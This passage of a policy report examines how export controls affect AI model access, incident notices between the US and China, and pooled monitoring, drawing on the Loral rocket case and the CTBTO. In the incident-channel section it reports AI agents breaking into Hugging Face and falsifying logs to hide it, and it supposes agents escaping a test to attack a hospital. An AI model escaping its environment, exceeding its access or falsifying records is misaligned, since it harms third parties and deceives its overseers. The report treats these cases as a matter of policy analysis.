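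Despite that announcement, 4E091 seems to have remained on the control list without any practical effect. Mayer Brown describes a policy of non-enforcement rather than a repeal, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) described the entry as "currently not enforced". When the June letter went out, therefore, no enforced entry on the list covered the weights of an American model.

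Weights nonetheless fit export law better than any other part of a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so handing them over is much like handing over a machine. In a pooled system, this matters most for the checkpoints that inspectors could request under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Because no export-control entry for weights is enforced, sending a checkpoint abroad is legally easier than sending chip designs, but BIS could impose a licence requirement by letter on the day of the request.

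A control on weights would not have achieved what the government wanted in June, because Fable 5's users never receive the weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Rozenshtein points out that such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some the company might need to repair the safeguards.

### Whether using a model is an export

The June order therefore depended on two claims that BIS had not made before. The first was that the model itself, and not just its weights or source code, is an item that the EAR control. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any other item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed, although the EAR's definition of technology requires such a link. That definition includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and does not refer to AI.

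The second claim, that letting someone use a model over the internet is an export, matters more for inspectors. BIS had taken the opposite position on cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, treating remote access as outside the EAR so long as no technology or source code changed hands. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived. The 2016 rule on definitions supported the same position, since it required a release to reveal the technology and did not count "potential access" as enough. An answer from Fable 5 does not directly reveal the model's weights, architecture or code.

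The government's best reply is that a rival could use distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. If enough answers can transfer much of a model's ability, it becomes harder to distinguish using a model from acquiring it. *Harvard Law Review* answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is translated into object code for a computer to run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chat window one. The analogy is good for a single user inside the United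 States, but weaker for an organisation abroad that makes millions of queries to copy the model.

Rozenshtein raises a different theory, that particular answers could be controlled technology. If a model wrote instructions needed to develop a listed cyberattack tool, the instructions would be the export, and the user would clearly have received them. This avoids the problem of remote access. But the order covered every use of the models, including drafting a contract, so the government would need to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disagreed about.

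In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending in June. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to settle doubts about existing law, and one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's old advisory opinions are better evidence because they are the agency's own reading of its rules.

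Lawyers disagreed about whether the order stretched export-control law. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they are meant to govern things like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses. That is a fair account of the law's purpose, but it leaves open whether answering a question over the internet is an export.

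### The lawsuit and the missing rule

A court might have ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, and its product ran on Anthropic's models. Legion argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that a limit in US sanctions law protecting "informational materials", such as books and films, covers the models' answers.

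Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge ruled on whether model access is an export. Other challenges could easily end the same way, because the government can withdraw a letter much faster than a court can decide whether it was lawful. The government could then use the same legal theory again.

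No general rule quickly replaced the letter. Kessler told the House committee in July that he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. In the meantime, he pointed to an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow that path, which makes the scheme sound less voluntary. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary entry in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for newly controlled items, with technical thresholds that every developer could read. A monitoring agreement would be much easier to draft around such an entry than around BIS's power to issue letters.

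### What a letter could do to shared monitoring

The most direct effect would be on inspectors who need to use a model. For example, a pooled system might send a Chinese tester to check whether an American model helps people make weapons. Under the cloud opinions, letting her question the model is not an export as long as she sees no code or weights and the answers contain no controlled technology. The theory in the June letter makes it an export to China, even if she is in Virginia with an American official beside her. Being a close ally's official tester did not help the British institute.

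A letter could also stop American companies' own work. If it barred the Chinese inspector from examining the model, an American training run that needed both countries' approval under the draft treaty could not lawfully start. Washington would have to either delay the company or break the agreement.

Mixed-nationality staff pose a related problem for the monitoring body. Steptoe, another law firm, observed that global firms might have to assign access to tools by citizenship instead of role. That could hardly work for an international secretariat, where French and Chinese analysts would do the same job. The letter of 26 June offers a better model because it cleared named organisations together with their foreign employees. A similar annex could name the monitoring body and cover all its staff. But Lutnick kept the power to remove any name from the annex at any time, and a treaty body would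 need a more durable commitment.

Evaluation results are harder to restrict. The June letter covered the models, not reports about them. Section 744.22(b) applies only to items subject to the EAR, so a letter could not lawfully require a licence for information outside the EAR. Knowing that a model solved 40 of 100 hacking problems does not help anyone solve them, so that result is probably outside the EAR. The same limit in section 744.22(b) protects chip counts, site addresses and power totals. Full transcripts containing working exploit code are different, and Rozenshtein's theory about answers would fit them well.

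That protection helps only if a company is willing to rely on it. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, because refusing would have risked criminal penalties over an untested legal point. An operator that received a letter about its quarterly declarations would probably stop sending them before disputing the letter.

Mayer Brown also considers a narrower reading, in which BIS was worried about what these two models could do in a cyberattack and was not claiming power over AI models in general. The events support this reading fairly well. The order followed a report about hacking, it ended after Anthropic blocked the reported technique, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. If this reading is right, most monitoring data is safe from a similar letter, because data such as a chip register has no offensive capability.

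The letter's wording fits this reading less well. It named the models and restricted all use of them, without mentioning hacking or any particular kind of output. Kessler's July remark about "tools" was not confined to cyber capability either. Even under the narrow reading, it would be hard to share the safety-test data that rival governments would most want. A pooled system would test whether a model can break into computer networks or help build a biological weapon. Those abilities are the most likely to prompt a letter, so the models that most need outside inspection would also be the most at risk of a ban on it.

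A letter aimed at China would also be easier to defend than the June order. The main legal complaint about section 744.22 was that BIS had applied a rule about a few countries to the whole world. China is one of those countries, so the complaint would not apply if BIS barred only Chinese inspectors, particularly if they came from a ministry with links to military intelligence. The government would still have to show that using a model is an export.

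Companies may also limit foreign testing without being ordered to. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving the UK institute its usual chance to test it first, according to a *Financial Times* report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision, so there is no good evidence that the June order caused it. UK officials reportedly fear that American AI companies are becoming more protectionist along with the administration.

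## Rocket failure reports given to China in 1996, and the 2026 US–China AI incident channel

In 1996, a group of Western engineers reviewed the crash of a Chinese rocket and sent their findings to Beijing without a US export licence. The State Department treated this as an illegal export of military services, and the American companies involved eventually agreed to penalties of $52 million. The United States and China now plan to warn each other about AI incidents, and the rocket case gives some idea of how much a warning can explain before export law restricts it.

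### The crash of Intelsat 708

On 15 February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket carrying the American-built communications satellite Intelsat 708 tipped over as it left the launch tower at Xichang in south-western China. It flew for 22 seconds, hit a hillside and destroyed a nearby village. The official Chinese death toll was six, but other accounts give about 100. The fullest public history of what followed is the report of the Cox Committee, a US House committee that investigated technology transfers to China. It is available on GovInfo, the US government's document site.

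Space Systems/Loral, which built the satellite, had US licences to send it to China for launch, but the licences did not cover investigating a failed launch. The failure was the third in 38 months involving a Long March rocket with an American-built satellite, and insurers had paid almost $500 million in claims. In March they refused to cover the next launch unless outside experts reviewed China's own investigation. China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold the launches, asked Wah Lim, a senior vice-president at Loral, to lead the review. He recruited engineers from Loral, Daimler-Benz Aerospace and Loral's competitor Hughes, along with several retired experts. They met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing, with no US government monitor present.

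The dispute was about the rocket's guidance platform, which measured the rocket's orientation. Chinese investigators believed that a wire in the platform's inner frame had repeatedly lost contact and reconnected, making the rocket veer. Lim's committee doubted this because the investigators could reproduce only the first seven or eight seconds of the flight and had dismissed a flat signal from another part, the follow-up frame, as bad data. The committee replied that a single break was a simpler explanation, that the fault might be in the follow-up frame or its feedback circuit, and that China should test each possibility.

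Lim's staff faxed a draft report to China Great Wall on 7 May and a final version on 10 May. Ten days later the Chinese engineers had stopped testing the inner frame and started on the follow-up frame. They found that the failure was caused by deteriorated joints inside a power amplifier in the follow-up frame.

The US government learned about the report when a Pentagon export analyst read in the trade newspaper *Space News* that Lim had faxed it to China. The analyst called Loral to ask which licence it had used. The State Department soon told Loral and Hughes to stop all related work and disclose what they had sent.

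### Why a diagnosis counted as a military service

The ITAR control "defense services" as well as military goods and technical data. A defence service is, broadly, help to a foreign person in designing, making, testing, repairing or operating an item on the US Munitions List, the official list of military goods. Rockets are on the list because they share much of their technology with long-range missiles. The help counts even if the foreign customer built the rocket. Loral accepted this in its settlement with the U.S. Department of State, and also accepted that a service needs a licence even when all the information involved is public.

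State Department officials illustrated the point about public information with an article from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Americans may give it to a foreigner without a licence, but an experienced engineer who hands it over during a technical discussion may be performing a defence service, because the choice of article conveys expertise. The EAR's exclusion for published information generally does not depend on who passes it on.

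Loral's export staff got this wrong. Their briefing at the committee's first meeting advised members that they could discuss anything in the public domain without a licence, and that they could ask questions and accept or reject China's conclusions. But a good question can convey much of what an answer would, as the follow-up frame showed. Loral seems to have known that questions were sensitive. Less than three weeks before the meeting, it had proposed licence terms for two other launches that would have barred its staff from asking questions or commenting during a failure analysis.

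Concern for safety did not exempt the review from export controls. Loral's president said he had let Lim take part because of serious safety problems at the launch site, and the committee did raise the danger to people nearby. But it also recommended changes to the motor wiring, tougher testing of the electronics and backup parts for the guidance system, all of which would help the rocket fly. A report that dealt only with keeping villagers out of the rocket's path would have been much easier to defend.

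### What China learned

US agencies disagreed for two years about how much harm the report had done. In June 1996 the CIA advised the State Department that the report revealed no significant missile know-how, but the agency had considered only the risk to ballistic missile controls. In August the Defense Department found a potential for moderate harm to national security and listed 18 violations. By May 1997 the department's export reviewers had concluded that the help was likely to make both China's rockets and its missiles more reliable.

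A joint review in 1998 tried to reconcile these views. The reviewers thought this guidance system was an unlikely choice for future intercontinental missiles, and that China may have found the fault sooner because of the report. They worried most that Chinese engineers had seen how Western engineers diagnose a failure, because China could use the same methods on any missile.

The Chinese investigators switched to the follow-up frame very soon after the committee's report, which is fairly strong evidence that the committee redirected them. They had already listed an open circuit in the follow-up frame among four possible causes in March, but had ruled it out by mid-April.

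It is harder to show that the committee made Chinese rockets better in general. In April 1997 China announced 44 corrective actions, which the Cox Committee found addressed all of the reviewers' recommendations. But any manufacturer might adopt several of those recommendations after a crash, such as better quality control and regular staff training. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, records that China reported 28 successful launches in a row after the failures of 1992, 1995 and 1996. That record is consistent with the government's case, but the company could also have fixed its mistakes without the committee's help.

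### The companies' answers, the penalties and the new law

Loral told the State Department that its staff had acted in good faith and that the harm "appears to have been minimal". It denied that any Chinese improvement came from its work, but conceded that it should have sought approval first. An outside member of Loral's security committee had advised on 11 April that any report should go to the State Department before it went to China, but nobody told Lim.

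Hughes concluded that its employees had made no unauthorised export. The State Department also charged Boeing, because it had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. Boeing (2003) said that the events had happened under earlier management and that Hughes had agreed to pay any fines. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing, Hughes to Pay $32 Million for Helping China With Technology*, the two companies kept disputing the allegations until the State Department issued formal charges in December 2002 and put the case before an administrative judge.

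Loral had settled in January 2002 for $20 million, without admitting or denying the charges. The U.S. Customs Service's *Customs Service Probe Hits Loral With $20 Million Fine* (2002) called this the largest fine that an American company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act, the law behind the ITAR. Loral could spend $6 million of it on improving its export compliance. It also had to appoint an outside compliance official and set up a document system that government officials could access remotely for four years.

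Hughes and Boeing settled in March 2003 for $32 million. The 123 charges covered Intelsat 708, a 1995 Long March crash and other satellite matters, according to SpaceNews. A second Boeing statement (2003) divides the sum into $20 million in cash over seven years, $8 million for future compliance work and $4 million in credit for past spending. Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003) reports that Hughes paid $15 million of the cash and Boeing $5 million.

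In 1998, before the settlements, Congress passed a law that returned satellite export licensing to the State Department from March 1999, bringing commercial satellites under the ITAR. The law also required Americans to get specific approval before helping to investigate a failed foreign launch, even if they already had a licence for the launch itself. In the 2010s Congress let most commercial satellites return to the EAR but kept a ban on sending them to China. The whole American satellite industry therefore faced tighter rules for years, partly because of one 200-page report. A mishandled AI incident report could provoke a similar reaction.

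### What the two governments have agreed on AI incidents

The September 2026 agreement to set up the incident channel and the dialogue on AI risks is a few sentences long. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' versions, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, while China's State Council calls it AI. At the same summit, the two sides agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

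In November Bessent described a wider agenda for the dialogue, in which he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models and discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Exchanging testing methods carries more legal risk than sending an alert about an accident, because it could teach the other side how to find faults in its own systems. The 1998 reviewers had the same concern about rockets. The legal risk is smaller for the many AI testing methods that are already public.

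Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In its summary, the Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI, but no major breakthrough was announced (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). By 21 November neither government appeared to have explained how the incident channel would work.

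Relations over chips had also worsened. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What they have left undefined

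The two governments have not said what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether the term includes a stolen model, a break-in that uses AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI (VOA). The distinction affects what a government would be willing to share, since a country has little reason to report an attack it launched.

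They have not said who would staff the channel either. Paul Triolo, the consultant who suggested break-ins by AI agents as a trigger, thinks technical staff could work from existing AI safety institutes. The American candidate would be CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* puts its budget at $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no equivalent central body. Several agencies share supervision of AI, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or records.

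The content of an alert is also undecided, and the governments might have little to put in one. Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The White House accord that leading companies signed in September doesn't require it either. The Super Intelligence Force, a body the Trump administration set up to review AI policy, is working on reporting arrangements, but it is not a regulator. If a company told the government only that it had shut down some misbehaving agents, Washington could tell Beijing little more.

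### One incident, three possible notices

If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could choose how much detail to give Beijing about the incident. Something similar has already happened between American companies. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

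| Notice | What it would contain | Nearest equivalent in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Agents run by a US company entered the hospital's network at 02:00. The company has stopped them, and the US government did not order the break-in. | News that the rocket had crashed |
| Account of events | The accounts that the agents used, the software flaw they exploited and the files they changed | The record of the rocket's flight |
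| Explanation and fix | The fault in training that led the agents to break out, how engineers found it, and what they changed | The review committee's report |

**The alert** should not raise export-law problems because, like a chip count, it falls outside the EAR's definition of technology. It may also be the most valuable of the three in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, warns that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this was not a deliberate attack. An alert could give that assurance quickly, though Beijing would have to decide whether to believe it.

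**The account of events** is mostly a record of what happened, but details of the software flaw need some care. The US control list covers technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a computer's defences. The entry exempts "cyber incident response", which is the exchange of necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The hospital's engineers and a national cyber emergency team would fit that description, but a Chinese military intelligence unit probably would not. The sender should also leave out the agents' working attack code, since the hospital can repair the flaw without it.

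The notice starts to resemble the 1996 report when it **explains** the cause of the incident. Suppose the company found that its training had rewarded agents for getting the right answer by any means, including by leaving the test environment. Engineers might have discovered this by retraining the model with different rewards and comparing how often it tried to escape. A Chinese developer whose agents misbehave could repeat the experiment and copy the fix. The developer would have learned a method of diagnosis, as China Great Wall did. An agent that reliably stays on task is also more useful to an army or a hacker.

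### Where the comparison with rockets fails

The most important difference is legal. Rockets are on the Munitions List, while a general-purpose chatbot or coding agent is not. The ITAR's rule on defence services therefore would not apply to most AI incidents, and the EAR restrict help from Americans only for particular purposes, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. If the company published its explanation, it could usually send it to Beijing without a licence, whereas in 1996 the ITAR could have required one even for published material. A private explanation might need a licence if it contained controlled technology or if BIS had issued a letter like the one to Anthropic.

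The cases also differ in that Lim's committee diagnosed a Chinese rocket's failure for its Chinese owner, while the hospital notice would describe an American system. A closer match to 1996 would be a Chinese company reporting that its own agents had escaped, and American engineers replying with a list of likely causes to test. Even a half-page reply could be much more useful to the Chinese company than a post-mortem on an American system.

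The 1998 reviewers thought the committee's advice could have prevented further rocket failures, and they counted this as a gain for China at America's expense. But an AI agent can cause damage on the other side of the world within minutes of escaping, so the United States has its own reasons to want Chinese agents contained. This weakens the national-security argument against explaining a fix, especially if the fix only stops agents from escaping. The argument still has some force, because developers may not be able to separate safety cleanly from general reliability.

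The comparison holds best for military AI. If the failed system was part of a missile or a military drone, a technical explanation of the failure could fall under the ITAR, as the rocket report did. Sisson says an incident affecting nuclear command and control should reach both leaders quickly, so the most urgent incidents may also be the hardest to explain lawfully. A government could still send an alert, since saying that a drone has crossed the border by mistake reveals nothing about how the drone works. The Shenzhen commitment raises a similar difficulty. Either government can promise that a person will approve every major military action, but showing the other how a weapon's software enforces that promise would mean sharing military technical data.

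Loral was a private company acting without approval, while a message through the channel would come from a government, which may have permissions that companies lack. If company engineers joined the call to answer questions, they would need to know beforehand what they could say. Loral's export staff had a few days' notice before the Chinese engineers arrived in California, and one of the staff later said there had been no time to get a licence.

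An AI incident could leave only hours to respond. The two governments could prepare by agreeing on a standard form for alerts and accounts of events and having their export authorities approve it in advance. A full explanation of the cause could wait for the kind of export review that Loral skipped in 1996.

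## How the nuclear test-ban organisation shares monitoring data with every member state

The nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) in Vienna gives the United States, Russia, China and Iran the same monitoring data, and export controls have rarely hindered this. It is the closest working model for a pooled AI monitoring system with rival states as members. But the CTBTO's instruments mostly record explosions from far away, while much of what AI inspectors would want to see exists only inside a data centre.

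### From a station to Vienna and back

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, it provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. At the end of 2025, 293 of the stations and 14 of the laboratories were certified as meeting the technical requirements, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

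| Type of station | What it records | Certified | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Vibrations in the ground | 155 | 170 |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 54 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles in the air and, at some stations, gases | 73 | 80 |

Seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations detect waves from an explosion. Analysts use the times at which the waves reach different stations to work out where they came from. The waves alone may not show whether the explosion was nuclear. Radionuclide stations help to show this by collecting radioactive particles and gases that a conventional explosion doesn't produce.

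The stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna in near real time, over a closed network of satellite, mobile and land connections. The network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. Software and human analysts turn the recordings into bulletins listing events such as earthquakes and explosions. The centre makes both the bulletins and the raw recordings available to national data centres. Governments decide for themselves whether an event looks like a nuclear test, so they need the raw data as well as the bulletins.

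Floyd, the organisation's executive secretary, writes in *Less testing was a choice* that the system can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. The system detected every test that North Korea declared.

### Equal access, with limits on use

Article IV of the test-ban treaty, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), requires the secretariat to give every state party all the data, "both raw and processed", and "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to everything it stores (paragraph 14). Paragraph 18 adds a right of access to all data made available to the data centre. Neither paragraph makes access depend on an export licence.

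The organisation opens its monitoring data to member states, but under Article II they must keep confidential whatever they receive from it in confidence and use it only in connection with the treaty. The organisation may request only the information it needs and must use the least intrusive methods that are still effective. Article IV lets a state protect sensitive sites and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. It also requires the protection of confidential information about civil and military facilities revealed during verification, which limits what the organisation may share with members. The confidentiality rules would matter most during an inspection, when foreign experts might walk past an unrelated weapons laboratory.

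The treaty is not in force because 44 named states must ratify it first and nine of them have not. The United States, China and Iran have signed but not ratified, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission made up of the signatories runs the network provisionally and gives them all access to its data, whether or not they have ratified the treaty. There were 188 signatories by November 2026, when Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that all 32 facilities in Russia were certified and that Russia was still sending their data to Vienna (Elena Chernenko, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, 2026).

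The organisation certified another infrasound station in China in 2025. The United States has accused China of secret nuclear testing, which China denies, but both countries remain in the system. Each host country owns and operates the stations on its territory, so its government could in practice stop sending the data at any time.

### Why export law hardly affects the data

The infrasound station at Fairbanks, Alaska, records small changes in air pressure. If the United States sends a recording to Vienna and a Chinese analyst downloads it, the recording has gone from the United States to China. It should still be outside the EAR, because nobody needs it to develop, produce or operate a listed item. The exclusion for published information isn't needed, and it would be a weak argument because only members can see the data.

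A seismic recording of a nuclear test can help an analyst estimate where the explosion happened and how large it was, but it doesn't show how to build the bomb. Radioactive debris reveals more about the bomb, because specialists can learn something about its materials from the debris. That is still far less than a design, and the state that carried out the test no longer controls the debris by the time it reaches a filter in another country.

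Seismic evidence about a country also often comes from stations in other countries. If a station in Norway records an explosion in China, Norwegian law governs the upload, so China cannot use its own export rules to withhold the recording. For a system meant to catch cheating, preventing a country from withholding evidence about itself may be as important as the contents of the data.

The data has little commercial value to a competitor and has civilian uses that governments are happy to support. Cuba, under a US embargo for more than sixty years, signed an agreement with the organisation in 2025 to receive data for tsunami warnings.

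There appears to be no documented case of export controls or sanctions stopping a signatory from receiving the data. Iran would have had reason to complain if this had happened to it. In March 2026, days after American and Israeli forces attacked the country, its delegation accused both governments of war crimes at a CTBTO meeting. *Iran Statement at 66th Working Group B of CTBTO* (Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, 2026) asks for training, "meaningful transfer of technology" and equal access to data and infrastructure, but does not claim that sanctions had blocked any data. In August Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) again asked for broader access to expertise and data, as part of a request for more training and resources. These two statements can't rule out a problem that Iran chose not to raise in public.

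### Where the equipment ran into export law

The treaty's commitments on sharing technology are much weaker than those on sharing data. States promise only to "promote cooperation" towards the fullest possible exchange of verification technology, so export law can still apply to the equipment that members need to collect, send and read the data.

In the clearest documented case, the US Deputy Secretary of State, John Sullivan, reportedly signed a waiver for a Maryland company to send broadband, satellite and wireless equipment to monitoring stations in Iran (Al-Monitor, 2018). US laws passed after the Iran–Iraq War restricted exports to Iran of goods that could also help a nuclear weapons programme. *State Dept Clears Digital Tech Exports to Iran* (Edwards, 2018) reports that the State Department told Congress about the waiver in January 2018.

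The CTBTO had asked for the equipment. According to the Iranian newspaper Financial Tribune, the supplier was Hughes Network Systems, which the organisation had hired to connect the stations. The stations would have given American policymakers live information about Iran, so US export law was delaying or complicating a project that served US interests.

The waiver's effect is unclear. Al-Monitor described certified stations at Tehran, Kerman and Shushtar, but Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Bahram Qasemi, called the report incorrect and said that the organisation had no active centre in Iran and was receiving no data from the country. Both could be partly right if the stations had been certified but were not transmitting, since a licence for a satellite dish does not oblige the host country to use it.

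Apart from the Iranian case, the public record contains little sign of trouble. The organisation handled 381 shipments in 2025 and delivered 350 of them to 63 countries that host its facilities. It also made urgent purchases for failing radionuclide stations in Russia and China. Its discussion of deliveries covers customs clearance and import taxes but not export licences. This is only weak evidence that licences cause no difficulty, because a supplier may handle them without telling anyone, and an international body is unlikely to use its annual report to criticise a member for holding up a delivery.

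A country can't make much use of equal access if it can't process the recordings, so the organisation supplies national data centres with computers, software and training. In 2025 it installed systems in five countries, including Yemen, which is at war. CTBTO (2025) reports that eight countries, again including Yemen, received systems with EU funding. There appears to be no documented case of export controls preventing one of these deliveries.

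The US government has donated monitoring software that it developed for its own national data centre. Experts from 25 national data centres were testing the part that analysts use in 2025, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The organisation is also moving its radionuclide software towards open source. Once anyone can download the code, the EAR should not cover most of it, because it will be published software.

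The treaty allows inspections on a member's territory only after it enters into force, which has not happened, so the organisation has never taken its equipment to a suspected test site in a rival state. It has practised in friendlier countries. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part in a simulated inspection in Namibia. During a 2025 field test in Slovakia, China provided technical support for a method that uses fibre-optic cable to detect vibrations.

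There is no publicly documented case of an export licence being refused for these exercises. Licensing could be harder for a real inspection, because the US control list includes some infrared cameras, magnetometers and other sensors that inspectors might use. The supplier would have to consider the country under inspection and the equipment operators' nationalities.

### AI data from outside and inside the building

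Satellite images are the AI monitoring data most like seismic recordings. A satellite can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment or a new power line without the operator's help, and the image doesn't show how to build anything inside. US export law would not normally cover a European company's image just because the data centre was in Texas. The test-ban treaty names satellite monitoring as a possible addition to its network.

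Data on power use is similar in content to the test-ban organisation's data, but someone has to attach a meter to the supply or obtain the electricity company's records. A station in Norway can record a Chinese explosion, whereas the evidence about a data centre in Texas would come from Texas, so US law would govern the upload. That should not prevent sharing a figure for total power use, though it might prevent sharing detailed readings from each chip.

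Chip logs, training records and checkpoints come from the AI operator's own machines. The nuclear equivalent would be data from instruments inside a weapons laboratory, which the International Monitoring System does not collect.

Keeping only the outside data would avoid most of the export-control problem, but it would be a much weaker check than the CTBTO's. Few other events produce the same readings as a large explosion on a worldwide network of seismometers, but a data centre training a forbidden model may use about as much power as one answering customers' questions.

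Another difficulty is that satellites would probably not detect small clusters. At 700 watts each, 160 H100 chips draw about 110 kilowatts, roughly what a supermarket might use, yet they could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about ten weeks.

Floyd told Chernenko that the nuclear monitoring network will never detect explosions with yields close to zero, and that states need consultations, confidence-building measures and inspections to cover the gap. An AI agreement would depend on inside access for a larger share of its checks, so it would face export controls more often.

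### What equal access would mean for an AI system

If an AI monitoring system copied the CTBTO's rule, every upload would go to every member, so the strictest export controls on any member would in effect limit what the system could hold. For example, if a cluster's wiring plan could go to Britain without a licence but needed one for China, the United States would have to either license it for China or keep it out of the system, in which case Britain couldn't get it either.

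Any state can sign the test-ban treaty and start receiving data, and the treaty says that no party may be deprived of its membership. If an AI monitoring system had the same rules and Iran joined, American operators would have to check again whether they could share each controlled field with Iran. US sanctions on Iran, which are separate from the EAR and can cover ordinary services, might also restrict fields that the EAR do not control.

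The staff of an AI monitoring body would also need access to its data. The CTBTO's secretariat had 340 employees from 92 countries in July 2025, and the treaty forbids them to take instructions from any government. They can work together on seismic recordings because nobody needs a licence to read them. If an AI body's files contained controlled technology, the deemed-export rules would apply to its staff, even if they were independent of governments.

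Tools may be the hardest thing to share equally. The CTBTO's national data centres can use fairly ordinary computers, but an AI monitoring system might have to send every member tamper-resistant meters and code for checking chip signatures, some of which could fall under encryption controls. As in Iran, a government might need special permission for the equipment even if nobody objected to sharing the data.

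The CTBTO collects a closed list of data types, and a similar list would make export controls on AI monitoring data easier to handle. Adding a fifth monitoring technology to the CTBTO's network would require a formal amendment to the treaty, while members can change the details of individual stations by a simpler procedure. An AI agreement could likewise make it easy to add a data centre and difficult to add a new kind of record. Export authorities could then review the whole list once, before the first upload. But AI developers change their methods quickly, and a list that suited one generation of chips might miss an important change in the next.

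Drafters of an AI agreement should be more careful about copying the CTBTO's promise to share all data, raw and processed. The promise works for the CTBTO because its raw recordings are harmless in any member's hands. In an AI monitoring system, all members could have equal access to site addresses, chip counts and power totals, while logs and training records stayed at the data centre for a smaller group of inspectors to examine. Other members would then receive the inspectors' conclusions but, unlike CTBTO members, couldn't check them against the raw data.

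## The US exemption for chemical weapons and nuclear inspectors

Chemical weapons inspectors have been visiting American factories since 2000, and US export law lets factory staff show them controlled technology without applying for a licence. This permission is part of License Exception GOV, which also covers equipment for nuclear inspectors. It would not cover AI inspectors, but it is the closest thing in US law to an exemption for them.

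### Why the inspectors needed it

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Some of the chemicals also have ordinary uses. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make common plastics. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague therefore inspects commercial plants as well as military sites. The United States ratified the Convention in April 1997 and, like every other member, has agreed to admit OPCW inspection teams, as BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities* explains.

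The OPCW recruits inspectors from its member states, which include China, Russia and Iran. Suppose a Chinese chemist joins a team visiting a plant in Louisiana, and the manager explains how the plant controls the reaction. If the explanation includes controlled technology, sharing it with her counts as a deemed export to China, so without an exemption the manager would need a licence.

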